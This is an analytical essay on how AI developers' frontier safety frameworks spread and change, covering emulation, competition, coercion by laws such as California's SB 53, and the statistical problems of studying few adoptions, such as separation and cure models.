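Organizations can also become alike without any of them seeing a practice produce good results. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) call this process *isomorphism* and divide it into coercive, mimetic and normative forms. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by governments or other powerful organizations. Mimetic isomorphism occurs when organizations copy others under uncertainty, such as when goals are vague or a technology is poorly understood. Normative isomorphism comes from professions,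 whose members share training and contacts and carry the same ideas between employers.

Mimetic isomorphism is likely in AI safety because no developer can measure how much it has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. But normative isomorphism could produce similar frameworks without any company copying another, since safety researchers take their professional ideas with them when they move between developers.

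The reasons for adopting a practice can change as it spreads. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell's *Customization Or Conformity?* (1997) examined the use of total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters used the standard version and gained legitimacy, meaning that others saw them as properly run.

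AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?* summarizes hypotheses that contact with other adopters would also have opposite effects in the two periods. Early adopters with more partners using the methods were expected to depart further from the standard version, while late adopters with more such partners were expected to follow it more closely. An early hospital could use its partners' experience to work out what to change, while a late one could use it to see what a normal program looked like. An analyst with only adoption dates might find that partners sped up adoption in both periods and miss the change from learning to emulation.

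Women's suffrage followed a similar pattern. Gilardi cites research finding that until the 1930s, countries' own circumstances were crucial to whether women gained the vote, and that international influences mattered more afterward. Eventually, modern states were expected to grant women political rights.

Scaling frameworks do not follow the hospital pattern if METR's nine elements represent the standard version. The policies of the first three adopters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each contain all nine elements, but only three of the nine later adopters' policies do. This comparison favors the early companies because METR may have drawn its list partly from their policies, and because all three early companies had revised their policies by the time of the comparison.

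Later adopters may instead have been conforming to the Seoul promise, which did not require capability thresholds. The titles of their documents fit this explanation. Six of the seven companies that published around the Paris deadline put "Frontier" in the title, as Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments had, and none of the seven called its document a Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that wanted people to notice its resemblance to Anthropic would probably have chosen a title closer to Anthropic's.

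If later adopters did publish mainly to look legitimate, their frameworks may do less for safety than one would expect from the number published. According to AcaWiki, Westphal and colleagues hypothesized that hospitals conforming more closely to the standard version would be less efficient. A framework written for a company with different models and customers could likewise be a poor fit for a later adopter.

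### What a framework could have shown by early 2025

Companies that learn from results would wait for evidence and then adopt the parts that worked, while companies that emulate would copy a high-status company quickly and closely. Thirty-seven days after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was developing its own framework, which was far too soon to learn whether Anthropic's policy reduced any risk. The speed fits emulation, but it also fits trust in Anthropic's judgment, competition, or preparation for the Bletchley summit. The different title and structure of OpenAI's framework are some evidence against close copying, although a company might disguise an idea it borrowed from a rival.

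Google DeepMind waited eight months, but it had little more to observe. Even by the start of February 2025, the five companies with frameworks had operated under them for only about 4.4 years combined. Suppose a company without a framework has a 1 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe, and someone thinks it equally likely that a framework halves this risk or does nothing. After 4.4 years without a catastrophe, that person's confidence that frameworks work should rise from 50 percent to only about 50.6 percent.

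The effects on the companies themselves were easier to see. Anthropic released the Claude 3 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 while its policy was in force, so rivals could learn that a framework did not prevent a company from releasing new models. They could also see that governments approved of such documents. Like the election results in Gilardi's study, these observations show whether adopting a policy is safe for the adopter, but not whether the policy achieves its purpose.

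However, many of the companies that published in February 2025 had decided to do so by May 2024, when they made the Seoul promise. Anything they had learned about the costs by then came almost entirely from about eight months of Anthropic's experience and five months of OpenAI's. Later evidence could have influenced whether they kept the promise and what they wrote.

Red-teaming is a better place to look for learning, because testers can find a dangerous flaw within days and a company can publish the finding soon afterwards. If companies learn from these findings, their hazard of starting a red-teaming program should rise more after a report of serious flaws than after an announcement that a rival has formed a team. The rise should also be largest among companies with products similar to the one tested. For example, after OpenAI reported on its tests of DALL·E 2, developers of image generators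 had more to learn than companies that made only chatbots. If companies were emulating OpenAI, its announcement of a standing network of testers should have raised their hazard even if it contained no findings.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment may also help distinguish emulation from learning. Two months earlier, METR had found conditions for halting development in seven other companies' policies. A company that emulates Anthropic would likely remove its own condition soon and perhaps adopt other features of Anthropic's new policy. A company that learns would likely wait to see whether Anthropic loses customers or the trust of governments, and might then change only the pause condition. Quick removal would still be ambiguous, because a company might be unwilling to keep a restriction that a rival has dropped.

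## Competition and coercion

*Competition* means adopting a practice, or declining to, because a rival's decision changes what the organization stands to gain or lose. A developer that drops a restriction because a rival has dropped it is responding to competition rather than learning or emulating. *Coercion* means adopting a practice because an actor with power over the organization requires it or threatens consequences for refusing. In 2025 and 2026, competition and coercion often pushed AI developers in opposite directions. Rivalry gave them reasons to loosen their frameworks just as California and the European Union began to require such documents.

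### How a rival's safeguard changes the gain

Suppose publishing failure reports costs Birch $1 million a year. While Alder publishes nothing, customers don't ask for such reports, so Birch would simply lose that money. Once Alder publishes, customers start to compare the two companies, and Birch would lose $3 million in sales by staying silent, so publishing leaves it $2 million better off. Concerns about staff and reputation can also push Birch to publish, for example if researchers who care about safety start leaving for Alder.

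If one developer tests each model for a month before release, a rival can become less likely to do the same. Suppose testing saves Birch $1 million in repairs, releasing first is worth $3 million to it, and Alder's next model is two weeks ahead of Birch's. If Alder skips the tests, it will release first whatever Birch does, so Birch gains $1 million by testing. If Alder tests, Birch can release first by skipping its own tests, so testing would leave Birch $2 million worse off.

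In a hazard model, the coefficient on exposure to Alder would be positive for the reports and negative for the tests. An analyst who pooled the two practices might find no effect of competition, even though competition determined what Birch did in both cases.

### The race to the top and the case against it

The "race to the top" that Anthropic hoped for depends on companies having incentives to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them. As evidence beyond the frameworks themselves, Anthropic points to rivals that have added classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests about biological weapons. Anthropic activated its own classifiers in May 2025.

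But the models were also becoming more dangerous. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that deep research, released three months earlier, was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Any developer with such a model had a reason to block requests for that kind of help, whatever Anthropic did.

Anthropic now also emphasizes the opposing case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

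Competition can also distort how a company measures risk. Williams and Freund report that another justification for the 2026 rewrite was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

A race to the top is more plausible for safeguards that are cheap and easy for customers to see, and a race to the bottom for those that are slow and expensive to implement. Anthropic, for example, says it could afford the May 2025 protections on its own, but that the strongest security measures might be impossible without help from governments and other companies.

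### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The first three adopters have revised their frameworks often enough to allow a rough test of both arguments. The table omits two Anthropic revisions from 2026 that mainly clarified or redefined thresholds.

| Date | Company | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | No longer promises to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programs |
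| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust requirements if a rival lacks safeguards; persuasion removed | More detailed reports on safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard excludes more kinds of insiders | – |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | – | More detail on assessing risk |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause commitment dropped; a high security standard becomes a recommendation | Regular reports on overall risk; public safety goals |
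| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | – | Thresholds for less severe risks |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | – | An oversight trust can request outside review |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer staff see complete risk reports | Must disclose redactions |

Five of the eight revisions loosened something and seven tightened something, so neither argument describes the whole record.

The clearest sign of competitive pressure is that companies' safety policies take rivals' behavior into account. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that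 it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets the company consider rivals when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, on the reasoning that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards.

These clauses show that companies expected pressure, but a company can keep such a clause for years without using it. OpenAI promised that before relaxing anything, it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public acknowledgment would let an analyst date the change. Google DeepMind's clause affects decisions about single models, so the company might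 rely on it without revising its framework.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed how its promises depend on rivals. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if others lagged, but now starts from weaker ones and will add more if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own and no more costly to implement. An analyst could test whether this written commitment leads to a race to the top by checking whether Anthropic tightens its safeguards soon after a rival does.

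Companies have so far not adopted many of one another's best practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated in December 2025 that a company adopting every leading practice already used by any of the twelve companies would score 54 percent, three times the median. A strong race to the top should have narrowed that gap.

There is also no visible general race to the bottom. Two months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Google DeepMind published an updated framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, described it as an overall improvement, despite a thin section on governance. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks. But it linked these changes to approaching legal deadlines,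 so the companies might have behaved differently without them.

### Modeling weakening as a second kind of event

A model of first adoptions can't detect any of this, because a company leaves the risk set when it publishes. To study revisions, an analyst can follow one element of the frameworks, such as a rule requiring outside tests, and allow two events each month. Let w be the probability that a company weakens the rule, s the probability that it strengthens it, and n = 1 − w − s the probability that it does neither. Then

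log(w / n) = α_w(t) + ρ_w R + τ_w T

log(s / n) = α_s(t) + ρ_s R + τ_s T

R is 1 if a close rival has released a comparable model without the safeguard, and T is 1 if a close rival has recently strengthened its own rule. The race to the top predicts a positive τ_s, because rivals' improvements should prompt more improvements. The opposing argument predicts a positive ρ_w, and both predictions can be true at once.

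Treating strengthening and weakening as one event can mislead, even in a simple count. Suppose six companies have a rule requiring outside tests before a model is released, and in one year they strengthen it three times and weaken it once. A rival then releases a model without outside tests. Over the next year, the six strengthen the rule three times and weaken it four times. None drops it, so each year has 72 company-months. The hazard of any revision rises from 5.6 to 9.7 percent a month, which could be mistaken for growing interest in safety. But the hazard of strengthening stays at 4.2 percent, while that of weakening quadruples from 1.4 to 5.6 percent.

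Coding each element separately also avoids judging a whole document. Williams and Freund reacted badly to Anthropic's version 3.0 at first, but came to view it more positively because of its new reporting. The Future of Life Institute recommended reversing some of the changes. Two coders could similarly disagree about whether the revision weakened the policy, yet easily agree that it removed the pause commitment and added risk reports.

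Timing is harder to model. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, has not happened yet. Its rewrite responded to what rivals might do, so a model that uses the dates of rivals' actual releases could miss the cause.

### Duties, threats and requests

Governments have used different amounts of force in asking companies for frameworks. A *legal duty* carries a penalty. A *credible threat* is a reasonable expectation of such a duty, for example while a bill is moving through a legislature. Under a *public request*, a company that refuses or breaks a promise harms only its reputation.

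| Instrument | Kind of pressure | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Public request | Embarrassment |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Threat of a legal duty | Nothing after the veto |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Having to show compliance with the EU's AI Act another way |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Threat, then a legal duty from January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |

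The White House accord of September 2026 belongs with the Seoul commitments, even though it has since gained deadlines. The EU code falls between voluntary and mandatory, because companies choose whether to sign it but the AI Act's duties apply to them either way. Counting the code as purely voluntary would miss much of the reason companies sign.

A company that would rather not publish will still do so if q × p × F is greater than the cost of publishing. Here q is the chance that the duty takes effect, p is the chance of a penalty for ignoring it, and F is the total loss from that penalty. For SB 53, the fine is a small part of F, and being sued by the state's attorney general would probably hurt a company more. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue because the publication duty covers only companies with annual revenue above $500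 million. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to California Legislature records.

A higher level of government can also discourage adoption, as Shipan and Volden found where states limited local smoking laws. The federal government put similar pressure on states with an executive order in December 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington research organization CSIS, the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous" ones. A developer that expected such a challenge to succeed would have had less reason to prepare for SB 53.

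### What SB 53 requires, and what companies published

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Analysts will therefore have dated reasons for revisions, although developers will choose which reasons to give.

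The law also affects system cards. Developers must publish certain information about a new model by the day they release it, and may do so in a system card. Publishing a card late, which was once embarrassing, could now violate the law.

| Date | Company | Document or event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | – | Governor signs SB 53 |
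| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| By the end of December 2025 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework |
| 1 January 2026 | – | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Microsoft | Revised voluntary policy; revised framework |
| April 2026 | Meta, Google DeepMind | Advanced AI Scaling Framework; Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework |

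The month for OpenAI comes from TensorFeed, a site that covers AI, and the month for Meta from CalcSnippets' *Meta’s Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

Companies clearly wrote some of these documents in response to the law. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) presents the December document as the company's way of complying with SB 53, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI likewise describes its Frontier Governance Framework as applying its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations.

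Meta's case requires more inference. Its 2026 framework added loss of control over AI to the risks it covers, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta had lobbied against SB 1047 and, through industry groups, against a similar New York bill. Coercion is a more likely explanation in Meta's case than in Anthropic's, because Meta fought such laws while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Still, Meta may have added loss of control because its models had become more capable.

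Having both a voluntary policy and a compliance document can hide the effects of competition and coercion. In December 2025 Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later it openly dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. SB 53 did not prevent this because it requires companies to describe how they manage risk, not to promise a pause. Analysts will see competition loosen commitments if they code only voluntary policies, but may see no change if they code only compliance documents.

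### Anticipation

Companies can see a law coming. If they adopt before it binds them, their dates make coercion look like a free choice.

Suppose twenty companies have no framework when observation begins. Legislators introduce a bill after six months, the governor signs it after twelve, and it takes effect after eighteen. Two companies adopt in the first six months, two in the next six, and eight between the signature and the effective date. As before, each company counts as at risk for the whole period in which it adopts.

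| Observation stops at | Adoptions | Company-months at risk | Average hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 | 120 | 1.7% |
| Signature | 4 | 228 | 1.8% |
| Effective date | 12 | 324 | 3.7% |

An analyst who treats every adoption before the effective date as voluntary will report twice the hazard reported by an analyst who stops at the signature. The error is worse in a study of a leader's influence on other companies. If Alder, a twenty-first company, published its framework in the month of the signature, it would appear to have caused the subsequent rise in the others' hazard from 1.8 to 8.3 percent, an almost fivefold increase. Stopping at the signature avoids this error, but it also excludes every adoption that could have shown whether Alder influenced the others.

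The actual frameworks show a different hazard in choosing these dates. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives 7 January 2025 as the day legislators introduced SB 53. Using the twenty Seoul signatories, counting xAI's draft and ending in December 2025, the three choices give these results:

| Date treated as the start of coercion | Hazard before it | Hazard after it |
|---|---|---|
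| Introduction, 7 January 2025 | 4/264 = 0.015 | 7/107 = 0.065 |
| Signature, 29 September 2025 | 11/347 = 0.032 | 0/24 = 0 |
| Effective date, 1 January 2026 | 11/371 = 0.030 | Not observed |

The law seems to have more than quadrupled the hazard of adoption when dated from the bill's introduction, but to have stopped adoption altogether when dated from the governor's signature. Neither effect is credible. The seven adoptions after the bill's introduction came around the Paris deadline, a month later. By the time the governor signed, most of the companies still without a framework were probably too small, or trained models too small, for the law to cover them.

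The date a bill is introduced is also a poor marker of when the threat of regulation begins. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire outside auditors to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, so a company reading the bill in January could not have known what it would eventually require. Companies also faced an earlier threat from SB 1047, which would have required a safety protocol and which they had to take seriously until the veto in September 2024. For scaling frameworks, only a few months after Anthropic published its own were fairly free of any threat from California.

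Anticipation can even delay adoption, since a company may wait for the final text to avoid writing its framework twice. An analyst could allow for this by including a term for each stage of the bill and interacting it with an indicator for whether the law would cover the company. If coercion matters, covered companies should change their behavior more than uncovered ones as the bill advances. This comparison is necessary because a company may publish soon after a vote simply because its next version was due. Google DeepMind published versions of its framework in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of seven to nine months. The September 2025 release, version 3.0, fits that schedule, although it also came ten days after the Assembly passed SB 53.

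Outside auditing is the next case to watch. CSIS reports that Illinois has approved a law requiring third-party assessments, which California and New York left optional. If several developers hire auditors before the Illinois requirement takes effect, the first may get credit for a practice they all expected to need.

### When voluntary practice becomes law

Companies also influenced legislators. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry best practice. The law requires large developers to publish them because legislators believed some were not reporting enough.

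The route from companies' frameworks to SB 53 was indirect. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) to propose principles for regulating advanced AI. The report recommends drawing on industry expertise and recognizing leading safety practices, a principle that SB 53's findings repeat word for word. Three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Companies' frameworks were therefore one source among several, and even OpenAI's compliance framework draws on METR's proposal.

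CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were mostly modest ones that resembled what companies already did. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely does not appear in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. This selection makes coercion look weak in a model of first adoptions, since a law that requires what most large companies already do leaves few to adopt in response. The law's effect should appear instead as a lower hazard of abandoning a framework among the companies it covers.

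Under the EU code, one company's improvements could become obligations for others without new legislation. According to METR (2025), signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If a leading developer adopts a better safeguard and others take it up, the standard rises for every signatory. A company that then adopts the safeguard is responding to both its rivals and the code, and researchers can't tell from the adoption date which mattered more.

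## Few adopters and an unfinished spread

By METR's count, twelve companies had published scaling frameworks by the end of 2025, and eight other signatories of the Seoul commitments had not. Twelve adoptions are too few to estimate much, and if more companies adopt, they could change whatever the first twelve seemed to show. Choosing better covariates would not solve either problem.

### What happens when a study stops early

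Political scientists often study policies that are still spreading. Mallinson and Jansa write that some of the early studies they have peer-reviewed covered only 8 to 12 of 50 possible adoptions. To see how such results hold up, they took 83 policies that began to spread in 1964 or later and eventually reached at least 42 states. For each policy, they fitted a logit model to the data up to the fifth year in which any state adopted it. They then refitted the model as they added each later adoption year, until the record ended.

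Every model had the same covariates, including the share of a state's neighbors that already had the policy, the state's ideological distance from earlier adopters, and its income and population. Mallinson and Jansa used these models to see how far the estimates moved, not to offer the best explanation of any one policy.

The neighbor coefficients shifted substantially until about 20 states had adopted. A few changed sign, and five were close to −100 when only a handful of states had adopted, which would mean that neighbors' adoptions made a state's own adoption almost impossible. Most coefficients then stabilized, but their statistical significance kept changing. Only 22 of the 83 policies ever had a significant neighbor effect, and for some of those it was significant at some stopping points but not at others.

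| Policy | Covariate | When the effect was significant |
|---|---|---|
| State lotteries | Neighbors' adoptions | Not with five adopters, but at every later stopping point |
| Tougher shoplifting penalties | Neighbors' adoptions | Only at the second stopping point |
| Protections for sex-crime victims in court | Neighbors' adoptions | Not with 30 adopters, then on and off, and again with 48 |
| Anti-hazing laws | Ideological distance | Only with 16 to 19 adopters |
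| Living wills | Ideological distance | At the first two stopping points, then less and less |

Berry and Berry's lottery result held up well. Their analysis ended in 1986, when 27 states had lotteries, and the neighbor effect was still significant in 2013, when 44 did, although the coefficient shrank steadily after 1988. The earliest lottery model, which ends in 1973, is less reassuring because it lists only five adopters and leaves out New York, Connecticut and Pennsylvania, which all had lotteries by then. Leaving out three of eight adopters matters far more than leaving out three of 44.

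In 2018, Hannah and Mallinson found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states rather than between neighbors. When they repeated the study with more adoptions, the ideological effect disappeared.

Such reversals are partly noise, but the causes of adoption can also change as a policy spreads. Mallinson and Jansa describe first adopters that are well resourced and well connected, a second group that follows regional or ideological leaders, and skeptical states that adopt later, once the policy has become normal. A study that stops early estimates the causes of early adoption. Switching to a Cox model made little difference to Mallinson and Jansa's results.

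They advise researchers to state how far a policy has spread, explain why it is worth studying at that point, limit their conclusions to the stage observed, and update the model later. They do not conclude that researchers should wait until a policy has finished spreading, and they decline to set a minimum number of adoptions. They specifically recommend studying AI policies throughout their spread.

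Twelve frameworks fall in the range where the estimates for state policies were least stable. Even if all twenty Seoul signatories published one, the count would only just reach the point at which the coefficients began to settle, and the sex-crime laws show that estimates can still be unstable there. But twelve of twenty is a larger share than twenty of fifty states, so the analyst may have seen more of the practice's spread than the count suggests. Mallinson and Jansa tested only policies that nearly every state adopted, and estimates for a practice that stalls could be worse.

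### An interval for the Seoul comparison

The hazard of publishing a framework was 2/147 per company-month between Anthropic's publication and the Seoul summit, and 2/129 from the summit to the end of January 2025. The later hazard was 1.14 times the earlier one. To see how uncertain that ratio is, suppose that the true ratio is r. Each of the four adoptions then had a probability of

π = 129r / (129r + 147)

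of falling in the later window. Two of the four did. A 95 percent interval for r keeps every value that would not make this split too surprising. If r were 15.7, π would be 93 percent, and the chance of two or fewer adoptions in the later window would be only 2.5 percent. If r were 0.083, π would be 6.8 percent, and the chance of two or more would again be 2.5 percent. The interval therefore runs from 0.083 to 15.7.

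An even split would not be very surprising whether the summit cut the hazard by nine-tenths, multiplied it by fifteen or had no effect. The record is too small to rule out a large effect in either direction, so it does not show that signing the promise had no effect until the deadline.

Statisticians call this interval *exact* because its calculation does not rely on an approximation that works only in large samples. The calculation still assumes that companies adopted independently and that the hazard was constant within each window. More data would narrow the interval slowly. With ten times as many adoptions and company-months, it would run from 0.58 to 2.2, which still includes a doubling.

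Very large changes are detectable even in a record this small. The hazard in February 2025 was about 32 times the average before it, and the same method gives an interval from 8 to 150. That interval is too narrow because the analyst chose February after seeing the burst and because the companies shared a deadline, but chance is still an implausible explanation for the increase.

### When a covariate predicts adoption perfectly

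Small samples can also produce infinite estimates. Before Seoul, two companies followed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and both had made commitments at the White House. The White House group had two adoptions in 43 company-months, while the other signatories had none in 104. The coefficient on White House membership in a logit model would therefore be infinite.

This problem is called separation, and it also arises when the leader was the first adopter. It occurs when a covariate, or a combination of covariates, divides the rows so that one side contains either no adoptions or only adoptions. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) cites a 1984 proof by Albert and Anderson that a logit model has an infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated. The analyst can check for separation before fitting a model.

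Separation is common in small samples even when the covariate has no effect. In simulations for *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on methods for clinical trials, separation occurred 18 percent of the time with 49 subjects, 3.4 percent with 98 and never with 490. For rare events, *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) found that logit models often broke down in simulations with 100 observations and an event probability of about 1 percent. It warns against treating a fitted probability of zero as evidence that the event cannot happen.

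The frameworks are an example of this. Naver and Magic, neither in the White House group, both published theirs within seven weeks of the Seoul summit. When the comparison is refitted as adoptions accumulate, as Mallinson and Jansa did for the states, the hazard ratio is infinite at the summit, 2.6 at the end of January 2025, 2.2 a month later and 2.6 at the end of the year. Even the last estimate has an exact interval from 0.6 to 10.

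The usual repair is Firth's penalized likelihood. Instead of maximizing the log-likelihood alone, the analyst maximizes

log L(β) + ½ log |I(β)|

where I(β) is the *information*, a measure of how precisely the data pin down the coefficients. The information shrinks toward zero as the fitted hazards approach 0 or 1, so the second term penalizes extreme coefficients and keeps the estimate finite. With a single yes-or-no covariate, the method amounts to adding half an adoption and half a non-adoption to each group. Adding a different amount would also give a finite answer.

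| Adoptions and non-adoptions added to each group | Hazard, White House companies | Hazard, other signatories | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.1 of each | 4.9% | 0.1% | 53 |
| 0.5 of each (Firth) | 5.7% | 0.5% | 12.6 |
| 1 of each | 6.7% | 0.9% | 7.5 |

The odds ratio depends heavily on the amount added, and the data can't determine what that amount should be. Firth's method has the advantage of not leaving this choice to the analyst. But *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey, 2016) shows that the method's penalty often adds too much information beyond the data, which makes estimates too small and intervals too narrow.

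The method also pulls fitted probabilities toward one half, as *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) explains. In the example, the fitted hazards imply 2.9 adoptions before Seoul, but there were only two. A modified version corrects the predictions by changing the model's intercept until the average prediction matches the observed rate. The odds ratio stays at 12.6.

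*Separation and rare events* shows that Firth's method can reverse the direction of an effect in large datasets when both the outcome and the covariate are rare. Suppose members of a trade association contribute 10 company-months with no adoptions, and other companies contribute 990 with five. Firth's method in this case adds half an adoption and half a non-adoption to each group, which gives members about nine times the odds of adopting that other companies have. An analyst who splits months into days or companies into pairs creates the kind of dataset in which this can occur.

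A test may be enough if the only question is whether there is an effect. The common *Wald test* divides the estimate by its standard error, and it fails here because both grow without limit. *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey 2024) shows that likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well the model fits with and without the covariate, still behave as usual. But these tests rely on a reasonable number of events. For the White House companies, the likelihood-ratio test gives a p-value of 0.026, while an exact calculation gives (43/147)², or 0.086. The exact figure is safer because there were only two adoptions. The exact interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.45 to infinity, which makes a very low ratio unlikely but sets no upper limit.

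A Bayesian analyst deals with separation by stating beforehand which effects are plausible. *Separation and rare events* recommends priors centered on zero that make enormous effects unlikely, which give finite, sensible-looking estimates. But when data are scarce, the estimates depend mostly on the prior. Suppose an analyst begins 95 percent sure that the Seoul summit changed the hazard by no more than a factor of three. The four adoptions narrow that range only from 0.33–3 to about 0.4–2.7, and an analyst with a wider prior would end with a wider range. It helps to report results under several priors, or to base the prior on how companies adopted earlier practices.

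These methods do not increase the number of observed adoptions. They also cannot separate the effect of White House membership from that of rivalry with Anthropic if the same companies have both.

### Companies that may never adopt

Most survival models assume that every member of the risk set will eventually experience the event. This assumption is reasonable for death but doubtful for publishing a scaling framework. If some companies will never publish one, leaving them in the risk set distorts the hazard.

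Suppose ten of twenty companies will never publish failure reports, and each of the other ten has a 20 percent chance of starting in any given month. The average hazard among companies that have not yet published is 10 percent at first, 6.7 percent after five have published, and 3.3 percent after eight. It falls because fewer of the remaining companies are willing to publish, but an analyst might conclude that the leader's influence was fading.

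*Cure models* allow for this. They come from medicine, where a cured patient will never relapse. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the usual version as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

Here S(t) is the share of companies that have not adopted by time t, p is the share that will eventually adopt, and Sᵤ(t) is the chance that an eventual adopter has not adopted by time t. As t grows, Sᵤ(t) falls to zero and S(t) levels off at 1 − p. An analyst can let a company's traits affect p, the timing, or both. For example, Anthropic's example might have raised p by persuading companies that would otherwise never have adopted, or it might only have hurried those that would have adopted anyway.

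To estimate p, the analyst has to watch until nearly all eventual adopters have adopted. Before then, a late adopter looks the same as a company that will never adopt. By the end of 2025, the curve for the Seoul signatories had been flat for ten months, but that is compatible with several different hazards among the remaining eight.

| Monthly hazard among the eight | Chance of no adoptions from March to December 2025 | Expected adopters over the next two years |
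|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.4%, the average before February 2025 | 31% | 2.4 |
| 3.7% | 5% | 4.7 |

All eight might be permanent non-adopters, or more than half might publish within two years. Judging such a plateau by eye tends to overestimate the share that will never adopt, according to *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024). Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a stricter check that requires fewer than 5 percent of those still without the event to ever experience it. With eight companies left, the model would have to predict fewer than 0.4 further adopters. They also cite a comparison of early and late estimates from six cancer trials, in which the early estimates of average survival were sometimes well off, in unpredictable directions.

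Whether a company never adopts also depends on circumstances. Mistral AI or Zhipu AI might never publish a framework voluntarily but do so if a law required it or a large customer insisted. Mallinson and Jansa likewise note that a state that a cure model classes as a permanent non-adopter can still adopt when its politics change. They consider these models most useful once adoptions have truly leveled off, which is hard to recognize at the time.

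### Practices that did not spread

An analyst who studies scaling frameworks has already chosen a practice that spread, which leads to what diffusion researchers call *pro-innovation bias*. Mallinson and Jansa cite work by Karch and colleagues showing that most studies choose policies that many states adopted. The Health Care Compact is an example of a policy that did not spread. It asked Congress to give member states authority over health care, and only four conservative states had joined when Karch and colleagues wrote about it in 2016.

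The bias can exaggerate leaders' influence. Suppose well-known developers introduce forty safety practices and rivals take up five. Someone who studies only those five will find that rivals always followed the leaders, although they did so for only one practice in eight.

Some AI safety practices have had a prominent first adopter but apparently no followers among the leading developers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged that a fifth of the computing power it had secured would go to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Many smaller practices have also stayed with one or two companies, which is why a framework combining the best parts of all twelve frameworks would score three times the median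 in the December 2025 grading.

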